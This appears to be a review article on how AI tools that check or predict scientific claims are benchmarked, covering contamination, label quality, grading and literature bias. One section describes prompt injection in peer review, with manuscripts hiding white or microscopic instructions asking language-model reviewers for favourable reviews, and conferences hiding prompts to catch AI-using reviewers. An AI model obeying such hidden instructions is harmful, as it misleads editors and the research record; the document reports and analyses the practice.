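Later models may train on a benchmark or examination once its questions and answers are public. In *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026), a program built on Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every theory problem from the 2025 International Physics Olympiad in all five runs. The model came out after the competition, so its training data could have included the problems. However, Huang points out that the previous best system, which scored 87.7 per cent, carried a similar risk. Leakage alone therefore does not obviously explain the improvement.

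Agents can also find a benchmark while they work. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination. At the mildest level, the search results show a benchmark's name or question numbers. At the next, the agent finds the passage the question was based on. At the worst, it finds the answer and only has to copy it.

### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

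The most common test for leakage in the training data compares a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff. A model that relies on memory should do worse on the later items.

Jansen and colleagues ran this test on all their claims and found almost no difference in accuracy. GPT-4o-mini was right on 66.1 per cent of claims from before its cutoff and 66.4 per cent of later ones. The figures were 69.4 and 70.5 per cent for o4-mini, and 67.2 and 66.1 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers concluded that contamination didn't play a significant role.

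The result is good evidence against large-scale leakage. If Claude had remembered every source paper well enough to use it, its score before the cutoff should have been close to 100 per cent. Smaller leaks are harder to exclude. If we treat all the claims as independent, Claude's difference of 1.1 points has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so the true difference could be around 3.4. That is a tenth of the gap between 66 and 100 per cent, so Claude could have fully remembered about one source paper in ten without failing the test. The real margin is wider, because many claims come from the same paper.

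The test has shown large effects elsewhere. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems taken directly from public contests, Zhang and Stadie found that scores dropped by 9 percentage points at GPT-4o's cutoff and by 9.5 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, compared with models that had later cutoffs. Neither model showed a significant drop at any of the other dates tested.

Whether scores drop after a model's training cutoff could depend on how the questions are written. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics preprints. Eight models scored on average 2.2 points higher on questions from after their cutoffs. The team then blanked out words in the abstracts of some of the same preprints and asked three models to fill them in. All three scored lower on abstracts from after their cutoffs, by 0.7 to 2.3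 points. On abstracts from an earlier benchmark, three other models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower after their cutoffs. The drop on LiveCodeBench also disappeared when the team had a language model rewrite its problems.

MATTER-OF-FACT's claims were also written by a language model, so we'd expect a flat result even if the source papers were in the training data. Rewriting may prevent a model from connecting a claim to its source paper, which would make the score less inflated. But the later items could also be slightly easier, which would hide a leak. The 2.2-point rise in *Test of Time* suggests that such trends can be as large as the effect the test is meant to detect.

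A drop doesn't prove leakage either, because training data legitimately includes information about the period just before a model's cutoff, and this information becomes less useful as time passes. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that were settled at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to human forecasters. New terms in recent abstracts could cause a similar drop in the fill-in-the-blank test.

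A small test could also miss a large leak. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published findings, reports no consistent advantage for older tasks, but it has only 40 tasks, so its margins of error are wide. An agent using o4-mini scored 64.6 on easy tasks from before the model's training cutoff and 42.1 on later ones, while its score on hard tasks rose from 12.2 to 20.1. The older and newer tasks also come from different papers, a limitation that *Reconstruction* (2026) notes in its own comparison, so the difference in scores doesn't measure how much memory raises them.

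Leakage can also change how models rank. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth on a set of forecasting questions whose outcomes all came after the models' cutoffs, while LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, rose from 14th to sixth. That set had only 94 questions, about half of them new, so some of the change in rank is probably due to chance.

### Stronger tests for leakage

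Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of ordinary test data can separate leakage from legitimate knowledge of recent events, so researchers need something else to compare with. One option is to look for a sudden change in scores at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memorised answers stop abruptly.

Another check is to compare the model with a control model that could not have seen any of the answers. Suppose the model scores 6 points lower on items from after its cutoff than on earlier items, and the control's score drops by 5 points between the same two sets. Leakage then accounts for about 1 point of the model's drop, and the rest comes from the items themselves or from fading knowledge. This works only if the control's knowledge fades at the same rate as the model's. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used a control that was much too weak, GPT-3.5-Turbo,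 leakage looked larger than it did with a well-matched control.

Using such comparisons, they found one sign of leakage in recent models, a jump of 0.078 in GPT-5.5's Brier score relative to forecasts that earlier OpenAI models had made in real time. That comparison had only 60 questions on one side, and comparing GPT-5.5 with other companies' models showed no significant jump. They also found no significant jump in three other models, but the tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11, so they don't rule out leakage.

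Rephrased items test whether a model depends on the exact wording it saw in training. A lower score on them may point to memorisation, but the model may also be easily confused by unfamiliar phrasing. A model that has memorised the fact itself will still pass. Items with altered facts reveal more. Ho and colleagues changed a number in a published table, so a model that relied on its memory of the paper would have given the wrong answer.

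Asking a model directly whether it knows a paper is an easy but weak test for leaked information. *IdeaScientist* (2026) asked five models about ten recent papers, and none recognised any of them. The paper acknowledges that this test can't detect when a model remembers a paper's method but not its title.

### Models that stop at a date

Telling models to ignore everything after a certain date didn't work in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), which tested the approach with nine models and 470 forecasting questions.

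A more reliable method is to train a model only on text from before the date. ChronoGPT is a family of such models, with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026). *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) uses the 1999 version to check whether Llama-2's apparent ability to forecast from old news comes from knowing what happened next. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, trained only on text written before 1913, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840.

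A model whose training data ended in 2020 could not have seen the published result for the 2021 alloy, so a correct answer would be a real prediction. But the 1999 ChronoGPT has only about 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 7 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards. A wrong answer from such a model might only mean that it knows little materials science. Comparing it with a leading model also can't show how much of the leading model's score comes from leakage, because the two differ in many other ways.

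### What the defences cost

Using only recent papers is the simplest defence, but it stops working as companies release models with later training cutoffs. Replacing the questions is expensive. *SciPredict* cost $336,000 and took experts 7,380 hours, or about $830 and 18 hours for each of its 405 questions.

Costello and colleagues had experts write new claims for SFBench, partly because they consider cutoff dates inadequate. Attaching a date to each claim leaves users to make sure that a model isn't relying on memory. New claims avoid most of this problem, but experts must both write and judge them, and SFBench has only 197. Some of these claims are altered versions of results in recent papers, so finding the original paper probably helps. For the alloy with iron, cobalt and nickel, a program that found the 2021 paper could see which metals differ, though the matching temperature might also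 mislead it. SFBench's claims and explanations are now online, so future models may train on them.

Unpublished experiments give the strongest protection against leaks. No model could have learned the results of the private tasks in *Science Prediction Universe* in training or found them by searching. But producing just 16 tasks took 260 laboratory experiments, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks without weakening the protection.

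For the public tasks, which come from published papers, the benchmark relies on rules and monitoring instead. Agents may search the web, but only through tools that record every request. They may not use the source study or results from similar experiments, and they must stop if they come across any. The tools don't block forbidden pages, and in almost a quarter of the runs, the agent made at least one request outside the tools, most often to download software.

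A program scanned everything the tools returned for identifiers of the source study, such as its DOI (a permanent code for a publication), and flagged 110 of 1,300 runs. Of the flagged runs, 41 per cent beat the chance threshold, compared with 42 per cent of unflagged runs on the same tasks. After adjusting for the model and task, flagged runs scored 0.053 higher, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.094). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.001 to 0.112, so a real advantage is possible. But because only about one run in 12 was flagged, even an advantage of 0.112 would raise the average score by less than 0.01.

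The scan can't detect a leaked result that appears without an identifier, or one the model remembers. In 42 per cent of the scored runs, the agent disclosed in its report that it recalled some result, though these runs scored no better than the others. The private tasks provide a check on both problems. The eleven configurations that completed at least nine private tasks averaged 0.33 on them and 0.32 on the public tasks. If leaks had greatly inflated the public scores, we'd expect a lower average on the private tasks. The comparison is rough because the two sets cover different experiments and the creators chose the public tasks partly for their difficulty.

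## How do labels and test design shape what a score means?

A benchmark score can mislead even if no answers have leaked, because some labels may be wrong and the items may differ from the claims people want to check.

### Where the labels come from

The labels that are easiest to collect come from the text of papers, but each is only as reliable as the paper it comes from. A benchmark built this way would label the 2021 alloy's transition temperature of 5.18 K as true because the paper reports it. It would also label the paper's finding about valence electrons as true, although the measured compositions don't support it.

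Papers contain few false claims, so researchers often have a language model alter true ones to create false ones. Suppose the model changes the superconducting temperature of a five-metal alloy from 5.18 K to 6 K. The new claim contradicts the paper, but some untested mixture of the same metals might superconduct at 6 K. Changing the figure to 60 K would make the "false" label much more likely to be correct, but it would also make the claim easy to reject.

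Experts can label claims that nobody has tested, though another expert might disagree with the label. Nearly all the errors listed in errata (published corrections and retractions) are real, but many other errors are missing from them.

Measurements don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they contain noise. The alloys' temperatures of 5.18, 4.49 and 3.61 K are far enough apart that a second set of measurements would probably put them in the same order, but two reactions with yields of 60 and 61 per cent could easily come out in the opposite order. *Science Prediction Universe* therefore avoids groups of experiments with nearly equal results.

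### How closely do experts agree?

In SFBench, one expert wrote and scored each claim, and a second expert scored it separately. If one rated the claim feasible and the other infeasible, the first expert revised the wording and, if persuaded, the score. The second expert then rated the new version. Costello and colleagues report that agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, rose from 0.56 to 0.74.

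Some of this rise probably came from clearer claims, since two experts can disagree just because they imagine different temperatures or pressures. But the experts had also influenced each other by the second round, so agreement between experts who read the final claims independently would probably fall between 0.56 and 0.74.

A program can agree with people more than people agree with each other, though researchers often assume it can't. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) shows this with simulations. Suppose two experts each judge 90 per cent of true-or-false claims correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree with each other on 82 per cent of the claims (0.9² + 0.1²), but a program that is always right agrees with each of them on 90 per cent.

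The same reasoning gives a rough limit for SFBench. If the experts' errors are independent and equally large, a perfect judge's kappa against one expert would be about the square root of the experts' kappa with each other. An expert kappa of 0.56 gives a limit of about 0.75, and 0.74 gives about 0.86. A program that scored 0.8 might be a better judge than either expert. One that scored 0.95 would more likely have learned an expert's habits or seen the answers. The limit would be lower if experts in a field tend to make the same mistakes.

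A materials scientist checked 100 of MATTER-OF-FACT's labels by comparing the claims with their source papers. The scientist at first agreed with 93 of the labels (a kappa of 0.86), then with 99 after seeing the labels and the language model's explanations. Jansen and colleagues say that nearly all the disagreements arose because the scientist had missed evidence that was hard to find. That is plausible, but a confident explanation can also lead someone to abandon a correct judgement, so 93 is the more independent figure. The scientist also noted that another 3 per cent of the claims broke the benchmark's rules, for example by referring to the source paper.

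Costello and colleagues object that this scientist was a generalist, not an expert in the four subfields. It matters more that the scientist had the paper. The kappa of 0.86 measures how clearly a paper settles a claim, while SFBench's 0.56 measures how closely experts agree when no paper settles it. Jansen and colleagues give no score for a person judging the claims without the papers, so we can't tell whether the best program's 72 per cent is poor or close to what a scientist could do.

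Kappas are also hard to compare because they depend on the mix of labels, as *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) discusses. When half the claims are true, two people who guess agree half the time, so agreement on 93 per cent gives a kappa of (0.93 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.86. If two experts each call five of 100 claims feasible, and only one claim is on both lists, they agree on 92 claims. But they would agree on about 90 by chance, so their kappa is only 0.16. Costello and colleagues kept SFBench's five scores roughly equally common to avoid this problem.

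### Why good test claims are hard to write

A good false claim must be plausible but definitely false. Jansen and colleagues told their language model to write claims that were clearly infeasible, "but not overly so", and to avoid claims that merely lacked evidence. Costello and colleagues also gave their experts drafts written by a model, but the first drafts were so hard to evaluate that they slowed the experts down. Drafts matched to each expert's speciality were easier to use, but fewer than a tenth of the final claims began this way.

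The experts still found hard infeasible claims much easier to invent than new feasible ones, partly because two experts can agree on a fatal flaw but may not agree that a new material will work until someone makes it. Requiring agreement therefore favours feasible claims that are fairly obvious. For example, one SFBench claim is that an aluminium alloy with tiny added particles can keep its grains at 10 microns or smaller as it stretches to more than four times its length. The expert scored it +2 because commercial alloys already have such small grains. A program could get many claims like this right by accepting whatever resembles existing technology, but would then reject real breakthroughs.

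The choice of fields has a similar effect. Costello and colleagues chose mature areas of materials science, partly because experts in those areas should agree more. They also asked each expert to write claims that a colleague could judge, since even two specialists in the same area may know different materials. These choices make the labels more reliable but leave out many of the disputed claims for which a feasibility check would be most useful.

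### How the choice of items changes the score

Test creators often keep only the questions that current models get wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a well-known benchmark of this kind, with difficult academic questions from many fields. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, checked the chemistry and biology answers against published research and found about 29 per cent wrong or misleading. The benchmark's creators later did their own check and put the figure at about 18 per cent. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully.

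Keeping only the questions that models fail makes this problem worse, because a question with a wrong official answer looks difficult. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and 50 have wrong official answers. Models correctly answer 80 per cent of the other 950, so the creators discard 760 and keep 190. The models' answers match almost none of the 50 wrong official answers, so those questions stay in. The share of questions with wrong answers rises from 5 per cent to 21 per cent (50 out of 240), and a perfect program would score only 79 per cent.

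This doesn't always happen. In FLAWS, Xi and colleagues discarded a planted error if the model that inserted it could also find it. Only 7 per cent of GPT-5's errors survived the filters, compared with 39 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but people still judged 97 per cent of a sample of GPT-5's errors to be valid. The stricter filtering may have made GPT-5's errors harder to find, though. GPT-5 found 44 per cent of Gemini's errors but only 31 per cent of its own. The other four models also found fewer of GPT-5's errors than of Gemini's, so the gap isn't only due to GPT-5 missing its own errors.

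*Science Prediction Universe* drew all its public tasks from journals published by Nature and favoured research groups with a strong record. It left out simple trends, which are easy to predict, and near-ties, which are hard to predict. It then chose 29 tasks to cover every subfield and 71 for scientific quality, the amount of computation needed and difficulty, which it judged mainly from GPT-6 Astra's scores in trial runs. These choices probably lower the scores overall, but nobody knows by how much. An average of 0.43 on these tasks therefore does not estimate how well Astra would rank the experiments in an ordinary laboratory.

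Using one model to judge difficulty can also distort comparisons. If the creators favoured tasks on which Astra did badly, they would have lowered its score more than other models', because some of its failures would have been specific to Astra or due to bad luck. On the 16 private tasks, which the creators chose without using model scores, Astra averaged about 0.3 and Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.41. These scores show no sign of the distortion, but the sample is too small to rule it out.

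How missing answers were treated had a much larger effect. Safety filters for biological risk stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on 56 of the 100 public tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 on 69. Other models ranked the experiments but used a wrong field name in the answer file, so the automatic grader rejected it. ByteDance's Doubao made this error 33 times and Opus 5 made it 18 times. The table shows average scores on the public tasks under three rules for missing answers.

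| Model | −1 for any missing or rejected file | Badly formatted files repaired | Repaired, and tasks without a usable answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 0.431 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.168 | 0.421 | 0.422 |
| Doubao | −0.126 | 0.315 | 0.315 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.329 | −0.329 | 0.491 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | −0.537 | −0.537 | 0.453 |

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rank last under the first rule and first under the third. The best rule depends on what the user needs. A materials laboratory could reasonably use the third, because Opus 5.5 completed 26 of the 29 materials tasks. The same rule would badly mislead a medical laboratory, because Opus 5.5 refused every medical task.

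The third rule could also favour a model that refused the hardest tasks. That probably didn't happen here, since the other models scored about the same on the tasks that Opus 5.5 refused as on the ones it completed.

### When most claims are false

Half the claims in MATTER-OF-FACT are feasible, but a program that generates hypotheses may produce a much higher proportion of infeasible ones. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could search earlier papers, it passed 64 per cent of the feasible claims and 23 per cent of the infeasible ones. If 100 of 1,000 claims were feasible, it would pass 64 feasible claims and 207 infeasible ones at those rates, so 24 per cent of the claims it passed would be feasible. The table gives the results for three base rates.

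| Feasible before filtering | Feasible among claims that pass | Feasible among claims it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 32% |
| 10% | 24% | 5% |
| 1% | 3% | 0.5% |

Passing the filter multiplies the odds that a claim is feasible by 64/23, or about 2.8, whatever the starting odds. Even odds become 2.8 to 1. Odds of 1 to 99 become 2.8 to 99, so a claim that passes still has only about a 3% chance of being feasible.

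The filter can still be worth using to decide which experiments to run. Suppose a laboratory has an endless supply of ideas and 1 per cent of them are right. It would run 100 experiments for each discovery without the filter, but only 37 if it first used the filter to screen about 156 ideas. Jansen and colleagues estimate that this filter costs $76 per 1,000 claims, so the screening costs about $12 and saves 63 experiments. The filter therefore saves money if an experiment costs more than about 19 cents.

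The calculation changes if the laboratory has a fixed list of ideas and can't replace the good ones it rejects. From a list of 1,000 with 10 good ideas, the filter saves about 766 experiments but loses 3.6 discoveries on average, so it is worth using only if a discovery is worth less than about 210 experiments. If half the ideas were good, that limit would fall to about three experiments. A weak filter is therefore most useful when good ideas are rare and experiments are expensive, even though most of the ideas it passes will then be wrong.

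### Who grades an explanation?

Grading the explanations in SFBench is harder than grading the scores. Comparing a program's explanation with the expert's isn't enough, because an infeasible claim may have several flaws and the program may have found a different one. If the two explanations don't match, the grader has to imagine an ideal version of the program's argument and compare the explanation with that.

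Experts give each explanation two grades from 1 to 5, one for correctness and one for completeness. Costello and colleagues convert each average to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, then combine the two with the F1 formula. A program that averages 4 for correctness and 3 for completeness gets 0.75 and 0.5, which combine to 0.6.

How closely two graders agree depends on what they are grading. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests agents that explain how parts of a neural network work. Two people agreed closely when grading the final descriptions (kappa of 0.8), but much less on whether an experiment the agent proposed would fully test its hypothesis (0.46). When they disagreed, the researchers used the lower grade, which sets a stricter standard but also lowers an agent's score whenever one grader is too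 harsh.

Expert grading is slow, so many researchers use a language model instead. Costello and colleagues consider automatic grading of explanations an open problem, partly because models can struggle to compare technical arguments. They also warn of self-preference bias, in which a model favours answers from its own model family.

FLAWS shows why a high agreement figure for an automatic grader can be misleading. Xi and colleagues had to judge whether a model's list of suspicious passages included the planted error. Two people disagreed on 32 of 285 cases, giving a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement measure similar to kappa) of 0.73. The automatic grader, which combined word matching with a language model's judgement, reached 0.93 against people, but only on the 253 cases where the two people agreed. That figure leaves out the hardest cases, so it doesn't show that the grader is more reliable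 than a person. Even on the 253 agreed cases, the grader was slightly lenient, counting 68 errors as found where people counted 63.

This grader used the same language model that had planted the error, so GPT-5 sometimes graded its own answers. Xi and colleagues excluded cases in which the same model had planted and searched for an error from their overall ranking.

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) compares a model with human graders more fairly. Four people graded 168 images against a written explanation of what each should show. The average kappa between two people was 0.53, and the model's kappa with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58. The model's kappa with the majority grade was 0.73, higher than that of any two people, partly because a majority grade is less noisy than one person's. A better test compares each grader with an average of several people. The model's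 grades correlated at 0.70 with the average of all four people, while each person's correlated at 0.59 to 0.66 with the average of the other three. The model was therefore about as reliable as another person would have been.

That result comes from images and may not carry over to scientific arguments. Zhang and Abernethy's two model judges, for example, disagreed widely about how often o3 had found the right error. Researchers therefore need to check a model grader against people on the task it will grade, and the sample should include cases where people disagree.

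## Does passing a check make a claim true?

Several steps separate an experimental claim from the fact it describes, and no check covers them all. Researchers write down what they have in mind and report evidence for it. That report reflects what they measured more or less accurately, and what they measured may or may not reveal the fact.

The claim that the 2021 alloy superconducts at up to 5.18 K could go wrong at each step. That figure could be the temperature at which resistance starts to fall or the one at which it vanishes, so readers may misunderstand what the team meant. The reported measurements may not support the claim. The team may have misreported the instrument readings, by accident or on purpose. Even genuine readings could come from a trace of some other superconductor in the sample.

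| Check | What it tests | What the user has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Literature support | Whether the written claim agrees with evidence reported in papers | That the evidence is real and sound, and that unpublished results would agree |
| Error check | Whether the claim, the reported numbers and the argument fit together | That the researchers obtained the evidence they report |
| Feasibility or outcome prediction | Whether the written claim fits existing knowledge | That this knowledge is right and covers the new case |
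| Reproduction | Whether the data and code give the reported numbers | That the data are real and the study could answer its question |
| Replication | Whether new evidence gives a consistent result | That both studies measure what they are meant to measure |
| Formal proof | Whether the formal statement follows from the axioms | That it means what the paper means, and that any assumptions about the world hold |

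Mathematical claims need no measurements, so a proof checker leaves much less to trust. For everything else, the untested steps matter a great deal.

### Missing results and misquoted papers

A literature check depends on published papers fairly representing what researchers have found. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 98 per cent of antidepressant trials with positive results are published, but only 48 per cent of those with negative results are. At those rates, if 100 trials of a drug were evenly split between positive and negative results, journals would publish 49 positive trials and 24 negative ones. A program that read every paper perfectly would still find about twice as many trials in favour of the drug as against it.

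Some journals reduce this bias with registered reports, which they agree to publish before anyone knows the results. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites a comparison of 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers from the same journals. The main results were negative in 56 per cent of the registered reports and 4 per cent of the ordinary papers. Researchers may prefer the format for ideas they doubt, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

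Citations can also misrepresent the evidence. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies that compared statements in medical papers with the sources they cited. It estimated that 25.4 per cent of the quotations contained an error and 11.9 per cent a major one. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) got a lower total by counting errors per quotation instead of per reference, so the exact rate is uncertain. Even at the lower rate, a program that relies on one paper's account of another will sometimes find support that the original doesn't give.

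Language models can add distortions of their own. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, cites a study in which their summaries overgeneralised scientific findings in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. Chauhan argues that a system which searches the literature, summarises it and then judges its own ideas would roughly double the bias in what it reads. An increase is plausible, but its size is a guess, because the figure of 2.18 is the product of three rough estimates (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2) that nobody has measured in a working system.

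Some evidence suggests that the literature is becoming more one-sided. Bao, Wu and colleagues analysed 39 million papers in medicine and social science for *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026). The share of papers whose abstracts reported no null finding (such as "the drug had no effect") had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Bao and colleagues attribute the rise to language models. It was steeper in medicine, where AI is more common, which fits their explanation, but other changes since 2022 could have contributed.

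### Retracted papers

Readers should not rely on a retracted paper, but copies without the retraction notice stay in circulation, and a model may have learned from one. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* tested three open models, without web access, on the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted papers. The models answered "not retracted" for 82 to 88 per cent of these papers. They falsely reported a retraction in only 28 of almost 49,000 answers based on titles and abstracts. When a model recognised a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason for the retraction.

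Tools that can search the web also make this mistake. In summer 2025, *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools with five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. ChatGPT 5 did best, but it answered all five questions correctly for only eight papers. Three tools designed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none. The scoring was strict, since calling a retracted paper "controversial" counted as wrong.

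A tool can also avoid retracted papers by inventing references instead. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, wrote 93 questions, each matching the conclusion of a retracted stem cell paper. ChatGPT-4o used retracted papers in 74 answers and recognised the retraction in about half of the 93 cases. DeepSeek-v3 used only one retracted paper, but it invented references in 82 answers.

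The problem persists. In October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT for a trustworthy article on how the protein TIGIT regulates the immune response (*When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, 2026). ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper that the journal had retracted in 2024 for falsified data. Human authors also cite retracted papers, and 60 of that paper's 529 citations came after the retraction.

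Some tools do better, at least with well-known cases. Tay reports in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* that several literature tools flagged a well-publicised retraction. Looking up every paper in a database of retractions is more dependable because it doesn't rely on a model's memory. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) built such a collection for arXiv, with more than 14,000 withdrawn papers, about 40 per cent of them withdrawn for critical errors. But a lookup helps only after somebody has found the problem.

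### Data that readers believed

In November 2024 a doctoral student at MIT posted a preprint, "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation". It reported that materials scientists at a large company had discovered 44 per cent more materials after they started using an AI tool. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to it. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who had just won a Nobel prize, called it "fantastic", according to Futurism.

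Acemoglu and his colleague David Autor later developed doubts and took them to MIT, which reviewed the case. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. Student privacy laws and its own policy prevent MIT from disclosing the outcome of the review, so it hasn't said publicly whether anyone invented the data.

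An automated check might have flagged something odd in the statistics, but it could not have established whether the experiment took place as described. Rerunning the analysis would have used the same data, and a literature search would have found other documents repeating the result. Somebody had to investigate, for example by asking the company or inspecting its records.

A paper that passes an error check can be slightly more likely to contain invented data than an unchecked paper. Suppose 20 of 1,000 papers rest on invented but consistent numbers, and a checker flags a fifth of the honest papers for real mistakes. All 20 papers with invented data pass, along with 784 honest ones, so the share with invented data rises from 2 per cent of all papers to about 2.5 per cent of those that pass. Carelessly invented data would fail the check, but someone who invents data can run the same checker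 first and correct the inconsistencies.

### Writing for the checker

Some authors have tried to influence automated reviewers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) describes 18 arXiv manuscripts containing instructions that asked language models for favourable reviews, in white or microscopic text that human readers wouldn't notice. One author planned to withdraw the manuscript, and another said the text was a trap for reviewers who were using AI against the rules. That defence is weak, because the trap could have worked without asking for a favourable review.

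The manuscripts were found only because their authors had left the instructions in public versions, so nobody knows how common the practice is. It has also reached journals, and Retraction Watch reports that a publisher retracted a biomechanics paper with an instruction hidden in a figure. Preliminary research suggests that such text can be highly effective at raising AI review scores, according to Information for Practice's *AI-enabled cheating points to ‘Untenable’ peer review system* (2025).

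Conference organisers have since used the technique on reviewers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the organisers of ICML 2026 hid instructions in every submission telling a language model to include certain phrases in its review. They identified hundreds of reviewers who had broken the rules on AI use, and rejected just under 500 papers, about 2 per cent of submissions, over violations of those rules. NeurIPS did something similar. One of its reviewers, Sören Auer, at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. Auer also objected to treating reviewers as suspects, but Nihar Shah, who ran the ICML effort, said it had overwhelming support.

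Hidden text is fairly easy to counter, because a program can remove anything a human reader wouldn't see. It is harder to stop authors from revising a paper until the checker flags nothing. This is good if they fix the mistakes, but they could also delete the details that reveal them. In Litvak's psychology test, the seven planted errors that every system missed were all deletions. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) models how such adaptation by authors and reviewers could turn individual weaknesses into a lasting problem for science. The model is theoretical, so it shows how the problem could develop but not how likely it is.

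### Would a checker reject a true surprise?

A language model that judges claims by how well they fit what it learned from existing text will rate a surprising claim as unlikely whether or not it is true. Mohammadi and colleagues found signs of this in models that judged feasibility without evidence, which often appealed to general plausibility instead of specific experimental limits. Searching for earlier work can make the problem worse, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Jansen and colleagues' tests.

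In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) measured how improbable the abstracts of more than two million papers were according to five open language models, all trained before the papers were published. The most improbable papers were over-represented among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work. A filter that rejected improbable papers would therefore remove a disproportionate share of the best research along with some of the worst. But the study measured how predictable the text was, and didn't ask the models whether the findings were true.

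Other results suggest that the bias is limited or correctable. The model that Wen and colleagues trained to compare AI research ideas didn't favour older ones, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't lead it to choose them. However, a new idea isn't necessarily surprising, and many machine learning methods are small variations on earlier ones.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) asked models whether anyone had already studied 40 questions taken from newly accepted papers. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98 per cent of the questions to be unstudied. In ordinary answers, it plainly said so for only 8 per cent, usually because it described related papers as having done most of the research. Among 22 models that read the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately, but their ordinary answers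 tended to differ more from their judgments. Building the answer from Astra's own yes-or-no judgment and separate checks of the cited papers raised the share of questions plainly called unstudied from 8 to 95 per cent. So the model could recognise new work, and much of the difference came from how it was asked. Recognising that a question is new is still much easier than recognising that a surprising answer is true.

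A direct test would measure whether a model can distinguish surprising claims that researchers later confirmed from equally surprising ones that they refuted. If most surprising claims are false, a checker could achieve high overall accuracy by rejecting them all, even if it couldn't tell the true ones from the false ones.

Human reviewers have similar biases. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues (2016), who randomly assigned grant proposals to evaluators. Scores varied systematically with a proposal's novelty and its intellectual distance from the evaluator. Bao and colleagues had 6,749 scientists rate ideas that AI had generated from the scientists' own papers. The scientists preferred ideas similar to their own, and they cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was novel. These preferences may be partly sound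 judgment, since the scientists knew the evidence for their own ideas. Bao and colleagues also trained a model on the ratings, and it predicted scientists' preferences much better than existing automated judges did. Such training could give a program the scientists' biases along with their expertise.

The main difference between people and language models is that people's biases vary more. Zhang and Evans found that DARPA tends to fund surprising work, while the US National Institutes of Health favours more expected results, so an idea that one funder rejects may appeal to another. Different language models often make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine model judges from seven families that was equivalent to only about two independent votes. If every journal used similar models, a surprising paper could meet the same objection everywhere.

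### Useful without proving anything

A check can be worth running even if it doesn't establish that a claim is true, because human reviewers miss many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a trial in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors. A program that found a third of the errors they missed would catch about two more per paper.

Checking that references exist is an easy but limited test. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that papers from 2025 contain at least 146,932 invented citations, and that preprint moderation and journals catch only a fraction of them. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked more than 97 million references in biomedical papers. Retraction Watch reports that about one paper in 277 from early 2026 cited something that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

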